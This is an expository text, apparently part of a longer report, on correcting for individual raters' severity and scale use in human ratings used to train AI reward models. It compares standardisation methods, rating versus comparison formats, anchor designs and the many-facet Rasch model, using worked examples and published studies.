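Individual habits strongly affect grades and ratings, and it is commonly believed that only the order of a rater's scores can be trusted. Wang and Shah (2018) challenge this belief in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. They drop the assumption of slopes and offsets and let each rater distort the scale in any way, as long as that rater always scores a better item higher than a worse one.

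Their basic case has two items and two raters. Chance decides which rater scores which item, and each rater scores only one. There is no order to use, because nobody has scored both items, and someone who relied only on rankings would have to guess. The obvious alternative is to pick the item with the higher score. But suppose the raters would give these scores:

| | Good item | Poor item |
|---|---|---|
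| Lenient rater | 8 | 7 |
| Severe rater | 5 | 3 |

If the lenient rater gets the good item, the good item scores 8 and the poor one scores 3, so picking the higher score is right. If the lenient rater gets the poor item, the poor item scores 7 and the good one scores 5, so picking the higher score is wrong. Both cases are equally likely, so this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that for any deterministic rule, there are some raters and items for which it does no better than guessing.

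A rule that uses chance can always do better. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with this probability:

P(choose the higher) = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

The gap is the difference between the two scores, and w can be any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One of their examples is w(x) = x/(1 + x). For scores of 7 and 5, the gap is 2, w is 0.67, and the rule chooses the higher score with probability 0.83. For scores of 8 and 3, w is 0.83 and the probability is 0.92.

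In the example, the rule is right 92% of the time when the scores are 8 and 3 and 17% of the time when they are 7 and 5, for an average of 54%. The rule works because the lenient rater's score always exceeds the severe rater's by more when the lenient rater has the good item. Choosing the higher score more often when the gap is large therefore gives a small advantage, even if no one knows which rater is lenient. Wang and Shah connect this to the two-envelope problem, in which someone sees one of two unknown numbers and must guess whether it is the larger. Thomas Cover showed in 1987 that comparing the visible number with a randomly drawn one gives a better than even chance of guessing correctly.

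The randomised rule can be less accurate than picking the higher score. If both raters would give the good item 7 and the poor one 5, picking the higher score is always right, but the randomised rule is right only 83% of the time. A developer would want the randomised rule only if the distortions were severe and completely unknown. Its guarantee also depends on assigning items to raters at random. If the lenient rater in the example always scored the poor item, the rule would be right only 17% of the time.

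For training a reward model, the more practical lesson may be that random assignment helps even when raters distort scores in strange ways. As long as every rater's scores rise with quality, so does their average. Wang and Shah solve the hardest case, in which each item has only one rating.

Wang and Shah also limit their claim to settings such as peer review and laboratory tests, where raters put real effort into each judgement. They write that in crowd work where people spend very little time on each question, scores may not agree with the rankings the same people would give, and rankings are often easier and faster to produce. Among people who rate answers for AI training, specialists who compare long answers about code may resemble peer reviewers, but someone who clicks through hundreds of short answers an hour probably does not.

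### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues tested the two formats directly using the HelpSteer2 data. For each prompt, raters first scored both answers on a 5-point scale and then compared them. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of judgement, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
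|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five criteria, squared error | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons differ by only 0.3 points, which is too little to favour either format. When the team later removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained their combined model, its score fell by 0.4, so a small change to the training data can shift the score by more than the gap between formats. They also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate all the scores. Kreutzer and colleagues had earlier compared the two formats on translations.

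The scaled loss outperformed the plain one by 1.2 points. These raters' grades therefore seem to have held more useful information than distortion, at least after the filter removed the most discordant judgements. The test doesn't show whether correcting individual raters' grades would have increased the gain.

The HelpSteer2 test does not show that rater severity is harmless in ratings. Each rater scored both answers to a prompt, so a rater's severity shifted both scores by the same amount, which is the harmless case. The result might have been very different if separate raters had scored the two answers.

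Ratings and comparisons capture somewhat different information. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because a 5-point scale is too coarse to register small differences. This may explain why training on ratings and then comparisons worked best. When the second stage instead used comparisons derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone.

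Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. The models trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on the RewardBench answers, and an answer with a reward of −15 was about equally likely to be the better or worse one. A developer who wants to apply a fixed cut-off therefore needs ratings, which reintroduce the rater offsets.

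### What developers do in practice

Early projects mostly relied on comparisons to handle differences between raters. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, which Shejole and colleagues mention only as an example of reward learning, learned from comparisons but also collected the 7-point scores that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed. Wang and colleagues trace the plain loss to two 2022 projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant. That loss pools all the raters and, as Raj puts it, models an average rater who may not resemble any real one.

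Developers also try to make raters grade more alike before they start. Lambert cites OpenAI's published InstructGPT instructions as a well-known example of the detailed documents that data buyers and suppliers agree on. He describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for adjusting the goals and methods, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. Raters may therefore change how they grade during a contract. If they do, mixing batches would combine several standards even if the same people did all the work.

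*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent account of a large human dataset. The dataset has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for coding, and fluency for other languages. As in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team collected grades from three to five raters per pair, kept the three closest, and used the scaled loss. The published steps include no correction for individual raters.

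Two companies supplied the raters. Grades from Scale AI's raters, who handled the general, science and coding questions, cluster around "better" in each direction, while grades from Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual questions, cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. These explanations can't be separated using the published figures, because each company's raters judged different prompts. Having both groups grade a few hundred of the same pairs would help.

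The difference matters because the scaled loss gives more weight to stronger grades. If the companies' raters use the words differently, Scale AI's pairs have too much influence on a model trained on all the data. Such a model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, against 82.4% for one trained only on the multilingual data and 79.9% for one trained only on Scale AI's. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to differences in how models learn to treat length and formatting from the two datasets. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell by 24.8 points for the model trained on Scale AI's data and by 6.4 points for the multilingual one. They did not test whether the grades also played a part.

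It is hard to tell how much human judgements still shape the newest reward models. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, but the balance between human and AI judgements in them is unknown. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI judgements or ready-made reward models. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check answers automatically. Even so, Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge or write data, despite having the strongest models that could do this work.

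Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues adapted their plain, margin and scaled losses to this method with little change, so differences in slope and in the use of grades can affect it in the same way.

Ordinary users also supply judgements. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, a comparison that removes the user's offset. But Lambert lists a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer among the most common ways to collect user feedback, and some training methods can learn from it directly. This is a rating on a two-point scale, and one user may give a thumbs-up to any acceptable answer while another gives it only to an excellent one. With only one answer rated, there is no second judgement from the same user to cancel that difference.

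## What does standardising each rater's scores achieve, and when does it do harm?

A developer who knows which rater gave each score can put the scores on a common scale before training the reward model. The usual methods adjust each score using only that rater's own scores. In the formulas below, x is one score, m is the mean of all that rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation.

centred score = x − m

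z-score = (x − m) / s

min–max score = (x − rater's lowest score) / (rater's highest score − rater's lowest score)

percentile rank = (number of the rater's scores below x + half the number equal to x) / total number of the rater's scores

The next table shows them applied to Ana, Ben and Chloe from the earlier example and to a new rater, Eva. All four rank the poor, average and good answers in the same order, but Eva saves high scores for the best answers.

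| Rater | Raw | Centred | Z-score | Min–max | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4, 6 | −2, 0, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 |
| Ben | 1, 3, 5 | −2, 0, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 |
| Chloe | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 |
| Eva | 2, 3, 7 | −2, −1, 3 | −0.93, −0.46, 1.39 | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.17, 0.5, 0.83 |

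Centring removes severity and leniency, so Ben's scores match Ana's. Z-scoring and min–max scaling also remove centrality and extremity, so Chloe's scores match too. No single slope and offset can describe Eva's scores, and only ranks make them match the others. Ranks remove any distortion that preserves order, but they also discard the size of the gaps, so if Eva gave a 7 because the best answer really was far better, her ranks don't show it.

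Min–max scaling depends on a rater's two most extreme scores, so one slip can shift the others. If Chloe's scores run from 3 to 5 and she clicks on 1 by accident, her 3 moves from 0 to 0.5. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a more robust version for training an automatic measure of translation quality. It z-scores the ratings first, then sets the bottom of the scale using translations that every rater scored 1 and the top using translations that every rater scored 100.

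Z-scoring gives all raters the same spread but not necessarily the same slope, because the standard deviation s includes noise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and Ana and Chloe both make errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ana's scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41 and Chloe's 1.12. After z-scoring, a unit of quality adds 0.71 to Ana's score and 0.45 to Chloe's, so Ana still has 1.6 times Chloe's influence, down from twice. Someone who clicks at random also gets the same spread as a careful rater.

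Each of the four methods applies one adjustment to all of a rater's scores, so none of them corrects for the halo effect or for a rater who takes a point off anything about politics.

### When every rater scores every answer

If all the raters score all the answers, centring can't change which answer has the higher average:

average centred score = average raw score − average of the raters' means

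The last term is the same for every answer. Ben's severity lowers all the averages equally, and centring raises them all equally. Centring therefore affects the order only when raters score different answers.

Z-scoring can change the ranking of answers even when every rater scores every answer, because it changes how much each rater's scores count. Ana gave two answers 6 and 2, and Chloe gave them 3 and 5, so the answer Ana preferred had the higher average. If Ana's standard deviation is twice Chloe's, the two answers tie after z-scoring.

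Agreement statistics can make centring look more useful than it is. In the earlier example of Krippendorff's alpha, adding 3 points to one rater's scores made agreement perfect but left the averages in the same order. A rise in alpha after standardising shows that raters had different offsets or slopes, but the averages may be no better as targets for a reward model.

The dataset in *ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was of this kind, with five trained raters using 5-point scales to judge 113,898 texts in which AI models assessed edited images. The researchers excluded one rater who gave mostly high scores with little variation. They used percentile ranks instead of z-scores because the scores were not normally distributed, then averaged the ranks for each text and converted the average to the corresponding point on a normal curve. Suppose 40% of a lenient rater's scores are below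 4 and another 40% are exactly 4. A 4 from that rater has a percentile rank of 0.6 (0.4 plus half of 0.4). If 85% of a severe rater's scores are below 4 and 10% are exactly 4, a 4 from that rater has a rank of 0.9. A text that gets a 4 from both has an average rank of 0.75, which becomes a training target of 0.67.

In leave-one-out correlation tests, this method did slightly better than raw averages or z-scores. A small gain is to be expected, because the four remaining raters scored every text and so their offsets could not affect the texts' ranking. The tests compared versions of the scores, not reward models trained on them.

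### When raters see answers of different quality

Suppose two perfectly accurate raters use a 10-point scale. One rates answers worth 6, 7 and 8, and the other rates answers worth 2, 3 and 4. Z-scoring turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Centring, min–max scaling and ranking also make the two sets identical.

The raw scores correctly order all nine pairs of one answer from the better set and one from the worse set. The z-scores order three pairs correctly, tie three and reverse three. For example, an answer worth 4 has a higher target than an answer worth 7. If one language model wrote the better set and another wrote the worse set, the reward model would learn to rate the two language models equally.

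The trouble comes from what a rater's mean contains:

m = slope × average quality of the answers seen + offset + average noise

Subtracting the mean therefore removes the quality of the answers along with the rater's severity. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that conference reviewers' scores likewise reflect the papers they received as well as their style, so any calibration has to adjust for who reviewed what.

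Centring can still be much better than doing nothing. The next table uses the earlier example, in which short answers deserve half a point more than long ones, and shows the average lead of the short answers when there are equal numbers of each. A negative number means that long answers score higher on average.

| Share of long answers scored by the lenient rater, and of short answers by the severe rater | Lead with raw scores | Lead after centring |
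|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −0.70 | 0.32 |
| 95% | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| 100% | −1.50 | 0 |

At 80%, centring restores the right order but keeps only 64% of the true lead. It corrects too little because the raters' offsets differ by 2 points, while their means differ by only 1.7, since the severe rater saw mostly the better answers. At 100%, no rater has scored both kinds of answer, so centring removes the difference between the two kinds. Estimating severity and quality together is a better remedy for unequal assignments, but it requires linkage between raters.

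The loss matters less if the raters' batches differ only in their prompts. Suppose one rater gets easy questions and another gets hard ones, and each scores every answer to their questions. Centring removes the difference in average quality between easy and hard questions, but that difference depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out in policy training. Dividing by s can still do harm if the answers to the easy questions are all nearly equal in quality, because z-scoring then makes the small gaps between them look as large as the gaps between good and bad answers to the hard questions.

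Random assignment makes it unlikely that one rater gets much better answers than another. *QoNext* (2025) describes a study in which more than 70 people rated language-model answers from 1 to 5, in sessions of 54 randomised question-answer pairs. The researchers z-scored each person's ratings and converted them back to a 1–5 range. With that many randomised items, the average quality of the answers should have varied little between raters.

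### Small samples

Even with random assignment, a rater with only a few answers may happen to get good ones. Suppose each answer gets one rating and all raters have the same slope. The squared correlation between the scores and true quality is then:

raw scores: Q / (Q + B + E)

centred scores: (1 − 1/n) × Q / (Q + E)

Q, B and E are the variances of quality, offsets and noise, and n is the number of ratings from each rater. Centring removes B but loses some of the signal because the rater's mean includes the quality of the n answers. It improves the correlation only when:

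n > 1 + (Q + E) / B

Suppose quality and noise each have a variance of 1, and rater offsets have a variance of 0.25. Raw scores then have a correlation of 0.67 with true quality, however many ratings each rater gives. Subtracting each rater's mean score raises that correlation only if each rater gives more than nine ratings.

| Ratings per rater | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
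| 4 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 70 | 0.70 |

In this example, centring can raise the correlation to at most 0.71, so the possible gain is smaller than the loss with four ratings. Larger differences in severity would make centring more favourable.

Raj estimates that rater offsets in PRISM had a variance of about 116 and the other errors about 534, which suggests a break-even point of at least six ratings. PRISM participants gave an average of 49 scores each, so sample size alone is no reason to avoid centring their scores. But the formula doesn't account for differences in the prompts and models they rated.

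Z-scoring needs more data than centring because it also requires an estimate of the rater's standard deviation, s. If scores follow a normal distribution, an estimate of s from four ratings is typically off by about 40%, and one from 50 ratings by about 10%. If a rater has given only two scores and they differ, the z-scores are always −1 and 1, so scores of 6 and 7 end up as far apart as scores of 1 and 7.

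### Raters who hardly vary

A rater who gives every answer a 5 has a standard deviation and a range of 0, so the z-score and min–max formulas both divide by zero. The developer can set all of that rater's scores to 0 or drop them, but neither choice is right if the answers really were all good.

A rater whose scores almost never vary can cause more trouble. If the rater gives nine answers a 5 and one answer a 4, the mean is 4.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the 4 becomes a z-score of −3. That large penalty is reasonable if the 4 marks the only serious error in the batch, but if it was a careless click, z-scoring has turned a 1-point slip into one of the most extreme scores in the dataset. The rater's scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a second rating of the same answer would help.

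### Raters whose standards drift

Using one mean and one standard deviation for each rater assumes that the rater's standards stay the same. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this by having 90 crowdworkers each watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. They didn't tell the workers that the last 100 clips were identical to the first 100. Half the workers scored each clip from 0 to 10, and the rest chose "good" or "bad".

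Among the 45 workers using the 0–10 scale, 27 gave significantly different scores the second time. The average rose by more than half a point for 25 workers and fell by more than half a point for 16. On average, workers repeated their exact score for a clip 25% of the time and came within 2 points of it 78% of the time. Drift was less common among those choosing "good" or "bad", where 15 of the 45 changed significantly. The task took about half an hour, whereas a contract for AI training data can last weeks.

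Standardising over the whole period can fail to correct drift. If a rater scores one point too high in the first half and one point too low in the second, the offsets average zero, so centring leaves both errors in place. Standardising each session separately would remove them, but each mean would then be based on fewer ratings. If a better language model had written the later answers, the correction would also remove the real difference in quality from the scores.

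### Why a machine-learning conference and an observatory reached different results

Organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried normalising reviewers' scores in 2012. Wang and Shah report that the programme chair, John Langford, found it "significantly harmful". Langford thought this was because the quality of the papers varied much more from one reviewer to another than the reviewers' habits did, and because the samples were small. In the formula above, this means a large Q, a small B and a small n, which is when subtracting a reviewer's mean does more harm than good.

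Wang and Shah also suggest that simple corrections fail because a slope and an offset don't capture the real differences between reviewers. But that isn't needed to explain what happened at ICML, because centring can do harm when each reviewer scores few papers, even if every reviewer fits the equation perfectly.

NIPS, another machine-learning conference, faced similar conditions. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) reports about four papers per reviewer. The conference's organisers had corrected scores since at least 2002, but they estimated reviewers' offsets jointly with the papers' quality and also showed decision-makers the original scores.

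The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which allocates time on telescopes in Chile, has used plain standardisation in its regular work. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, gives the formula:

new grade = average of all referees' means + (average of all referees' standard deviations / referee's standard deviation) × (grade − referee's mean)

This is a z-score converted back to the original scale. It suits ESO's conditions much better than it suited ICML's. ESO referees graded a median of 70 proposals per session, and all six members of a panel graded every proposal assigned to it, except where they had a conflict of interest. With so many grades, each referee's mean and standard deviation were fairly precise. Members of the same panel also graded almost the same proposals, so differences between their means were mostly due to severity.

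The assumption is weaker between panels. ESO had 13 panels, covering different areas of astronomy, and combined their grades into one ranked list for each telescope. Giving all referees the same mean helps if some panels are harsher than others. But if one panel receives stronger proposals, the correction removes those proposals' advantage, as in the example of the two accurate raters.

Standardising can also change scores that have an agreed meaning. On ESO's scale, 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst, and referees knew that a final average above 3.0 meant rejection. Suppose a referee's mean is 0.4 worse than average and their spread is typical. If they give a proposal 3.2 to reject it, standardising changes the grade to 2.8. ESO typically calculated the means and standard deviations only from grades between 1.0 and 2.99, so rejections did not affect the correction. Patat writes that referees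 never agreed on why or how to calibrate grades. A developer would face a similar problem with a safety scale on which 1 means that no user should see the answer.

### Standardising when ranking translation systems

Riley and colleagues tested how much normalisation helps under different ways of assigning translations to raters. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations as major or minor, and a formula turned the errors into penalty points, so harsh raters produced larger scores. There were seven raters for English to German and six for English to Chinese. Three of them judged each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing different subsets of the ratings.

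They measured stability by comparing pairs of simulated studies. A pair counted as stable if every statistically significant difference between systems in one study pointed in the same direction in the other. They compared raw scores with three kinds of normalisation:

- **Mean normalisation** multiplied each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters had the same mean.
- **Error normalisation** did the same and then gave more weight to raters who had found more errors, on the theory that experts miss real errors more often than they invent false ones.
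- **Z-scoring** gave all raters the same mean and standard deviation.

Z-scoring produced the most stable rankings, but the size of the gain depended on how the rating was divided among raters. When the same rater judged every system's translation of a document and all raters did equal amounts of work, the gain was modest, and for German it nearly disappeared in larger studies. The gain was much larger when a few raters did most of the rating, or when chance could give one system more lenient raters than another. In the latter case, mean normalisation helped almost as much as z-scoring and error normalisation helped little, so most of the benefit seems to have come from correcting severity.

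Better ways of assigning translations to raters often helped more than normalising the scores. For German, having one rater judge all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scoring only weakly, because it helps most in studies that don't follow their other advice.

They also point out that a stable ranking may be wrong. Their measure would not penalise a method that hid a real difference between two systems in every study. Their simulations assigned systems to raters at random, so they didn't test what happens when some raters consistently receive better translations.

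### What happens when models learn from standardised scores

The closest experiment to reward modelling is the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues. Sixteen university students who knew German and English rated the 800 translations, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Raters judged some items twice, which let the researchers check whether each rater was consistent.

| Judgements | Alpha between raters |
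|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0.231 |
| Standardised ratings | 0.282 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 |

Z-scoring raised agreement significantly, but dropping the less consistent half of the raters raised it over four times as much. Many raters disagreed with their own earlier ratings, which z-scoring can't fix, and the average alpha between a rater's earlier and later ratings was only 0.40.

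Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models and tested them on 1,314 new translations. They compared each model's scores with translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference. Fewer edits are better, so a good reward model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with the edit rate. They also used each reward model to train a translation system and measured that system's quality in BLEU points.

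| Reward model trained on | Correlation with edit rate | BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting system) | – | 27.0 |
| Standardised ratings | −0.219 | 28.1 |
| Comparisons | −0.131 | 27.8 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most consistent raters | −0.234 | 28.1 |
| Simulated ratings based on references | −0.257 | 28.2 |

Standardised ratings worked better than comparisons, but no reward model was trained on the raw ratings, so this doesn't show how much standardising helped. The two kinds of judgement also came from different people, and the reward models used different losses. All the models also learned from a much larger set of automatically scored translations, which supplied about 80% of the training batches.

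Standardising also probably made little difference to the reward model. The researchers' statistical test covered every pair of raters, so each pair must have scored some of the same translations. This suggests that all 16 raters scored every translation. If they did, subtracting each rater's mean could not have changed the order of the translations' average scores, and only dividing by each rater's standard deviation could have.

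For Google's translation metric *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a language model by squared error to predict human scores for translations, much as a reward model is trained on ratings. They report that z-scoring often helps with 0–100 ratings from non-experts, who use the scale in different ways, but not with scores from a small group of professionals who follow detailed rules for marking errors. This fits the idea that standardising is most useful when raters have little shared guidance.

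Juraska and colleagues used z-scores when they trained on the non-expert ratings alone. When they mixed the non-expert ratings with the professionals' scores, raw ratings converted to the professionals' scale gave the best results. They do not explain why, but z-scoring may have removed real differences in quality between batches, which the model needed to combine the two sources. They do not report the effect of z-scoring separately, so its size is unknown.

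Yu and colleagues did more than standardise scores when they trained a robot to press a button. Their learning method used feedback directly as reward and worked poorly unless some of the feedback was negative, so a lenient rater who gave bad moves a 6 could encourage them. The researchers' correction, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, then adds each new score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. It also gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group.

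The researchers trained a separate model on each worker's feedback and ran each one 10 times on the real robot. Rewards for a run could range from −50 to 14. Models trained with STEADY scored higher on average than those trained in other ways:

| Alternative | Average advantage of STEADY |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" feedback | 4.22 |
| 0–10 scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| 0–10 scores, with anything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 |
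| 0–10 scores, with anything above the recent average counted as good | 6.07 |

The last alternative is a form of centring, and it did slightly worse than using a fixed midpoint. One likely reason is that the recent average rises after a run of good moves, so the next adequate move counts as bad. This is the same problem as with the two accurate raters, but within one person's scores. Yu and colleagues did not report a test of the difference between the two alternatives, and it may be due to chance. Each model learned from only one person, so the experiment also does not show whether STEADY would help a reward model that pools scores from many raters.

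## How can a rater's severity be estimated separately from the quality of the answers?

Centring goes wrong when one rater sees better answers than another, because a rater's mean mixes severity with quality. A developer can separate the two by giving some of the same answers to several raters and then estimating severity and quality together. The simplest model for this drops the slope from the earlier equation:

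score = quality + offset + noise

Suppose rater 1 scores answers X and Y, and rater 2 scores Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 4 | – |
| Rater 2 | – | 2 | 3 |
| Raw average | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Adjusted to rater 1's scale | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Y and Z have the same raw average. But both raters scored Y, and rater 2 scored it 2 points lower, which suggests that rater 2 is 2 points harsher than rater 1. Adding 2 to both of rater 2's scores raises Z to 5 and makes the two scores for Y equal. Z now ranks above Y, as it did in the scores from rater 2, the only rater who scored both.

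The whole correction depends on one shared answer. If rater 2 meant to give Y a 3 and misclicked, the gap in severity should be 1 point, and Z should be equal in quality to Y. Nothing in the table would reveal the mistake, because the model estimates four numbers (three qualities and one difference in severity) from four scores, so it always fits perfectly.

Now take away the overlap. Rater 2 scores a new answer, W, instead of Y, and gives it a 2.

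| If rater 2 is harsher by | X | Y | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 points | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Every row fits the four scores equally well. X is still 2 points better than Y, and Z is 1 point better than W, but Z could be better or worse than X. Thousands more ratings wouldn't show whether X or Z is better if the two raters never scored the same answer.

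Even if every rater scores every answer, the scores alone can't determine the raters' absolute severity. Li and Bampis (2016) prove this for video ratings in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*. With 30 viewers and 200 videos, there are 6,000 scores and 230 unknowns (one offset per viewer and one quality per video), but only 229 independent equations. Adding a point to every video's quality and subtracting a point from every viewer's offset leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to add a condition, usually that the offsets average zero. This makes each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so the model can't be used to detect that a whole workforce is lenient.

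If two groups of raters have no answers in common, each group needs its own condition. Software that sets the average offset to zero within each group treats the groups as equally severe on average, and the adjusted scores look as trustworthy as any others. Developers can check for such groups before fitting the model by linking every two raters who scored the same answer and seeing whether the links join all the raters into one group.

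### Designing the work so that raters overlap

Severity estimates for a connected set of raters can still be very imprecise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated difference in severity between two raters has a standard error of √(2/k), where k is the number of answers both scored. That is 1.41 points for one shared answer, 0.45 for ten and 0.20 for fifty.

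Errors also add up when two raters are linked only through a chain of other raters. Suppose rater A shares ten answers with B, B shares ten others with C, and so on through ten links. The estimated difference between the first and last raters has a standard error of 1.41 points, the same as if they had shared a single answer.

Anchor outputs are answers that every rater scores, mixed in with their other work, so any two raters can be compared directly instead of through a long chain. Ten anchors give a standard error of 0.45 for the difference in severity between any two raters, even if they share no other answers. Unlike a gold question, an anchor doesn't need an accepted answer, because relative severity is estimated only by comparing raters' scores on the same output. The anchors should cover poor and good answers and the main types of task, because an offset measured on good coding answers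 may not apply to bad essays.

Anchors that experts have already scored can also show whether the whole group is lenient. A second editorial by Eckes introduces such a study by Engelhard, Wang and Wind, who compared 20 raters' scores for 100 school essays with those of three experts. This comparison measures only how far the raters differ from the experts, who may have their own biases.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest collecting three to five ratings per output, but they warn that repeated ratings alone aren't enough. If the same three people always score the same answers, their scores are linked to each other through shared answers but not to any other rater's. Varying which raters are grouped together fixes this without requiring more ratings.

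If 100 raters each score the same 50 anchor answers, a developer pays for 5,000 ratings of only 50 answers. A reward model would probably learn more from 5,000 ratings of different answers. It may be a better use of the money to have fewer anchors and apply shrinkage, which pulls uncertain severity estimates towards that of the average rater.

Raters can also be linked through similar answers. In the earlier example with the 80/20 split, centring recovered only 0.32 of the short answers' half-point lead. A model with one quality for long answers, one for short answers and an offset for each rater recovers the full half point, because short answers lead by that much within each rater's scores. It would also work with a 95/5 split, but not if each rater scored only one kind of answer. A reward model that learned an offset for each rater during training could use the same information. This approach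 assumes that the long answers each rater saw were equally good on average, an assumption that isn't needed with anchors.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, avoids the additive model's assumption of equal steps by predicting the probability of each score:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold(k)

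P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. All the terms on the right are measured in logits.

Higher answer quality makes every step up the scale more likely. Criterion difficulty accounts for differences between criteria, since high scores may be rarer for accuracy, say, than for clarity. Rater severity lowers the log-odds of every step by the same amount. The threshold is the difficulty of one particular step, so moving from 6 to 7 can be much harder than moving from 3 to 4.

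Here is an invented example with a 1–3 scale, thresholds of −1 and 1, and a criterion difficulty of 0:

| Quality | Rater severity | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | under 1% | 5% | 95% | 2.95 |
| 4 | 1 | under 1% | 12% | 88% | 2.88 |

The harsher rater takes about 0.4 points off the first answer but less than 0.1 off the second, because the second is so good that even a harsh rater usually gives it top marks. Subtracting the same offset from both scores would overcorrect the second.

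In the simplest version of the model, all raters share the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version with separate thresholds for each rater, which also captures centrality. If a rater's thresholds are −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1, the chance that they give the first answer a 2 rises from 47% to 87%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality, and closely spaced ones indicate extremity. One passage in their paper reverses this, but their analysis treats widely spaced thresholds as centrality, as the formula implies.

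The model has no slope for each rater. As *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out, it assumes that all raters are competent and differ only in how readily they give a pass. A rater who clicks at random still gets a severity estimate, but it means very little. The model also assumes that each rater's severity is the same for all answers and at all times, which is false if the rater drifts or is harsh only about politics.

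Analysts therefore need to check how well the model fits the ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries. It reports the typical error in predicting a rating, tests whether the estimates are precise enough to tell the summaries apart, and confirms that raters used all five points of the scale.

The model can also overstate its precision because it counts each extra rating of the same piece of work as new evidence. Ten ratings of one answer provide little evidence about how well a system answers other questions. Hierarchical rater models address this by first estimating which category a piece of work belongs in, then how well each rater identifies that category. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applies such a model to scores for mathematics lessons in American schools.

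Hardy's data also show that scores can remain unreliable after a correction for severity. The 63 raters had passed certification exams and attended biweekly sessions to keep their standards aligned. On four criteria, the reliability of their scores for comparing teachers was only 0.09 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. This measure already excludes overall differences in severity, so correcting for them would not raise it. Some of the unreliability comes from real differences between a teacher's lessons, but much of it may come from raters disagreeing about the same lesson.

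### Did the correction reveal the best summariser?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's news summaries is the fullest application of the Rasch model to ratings of AI outputs. It covers 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, who scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on 7-point scales.

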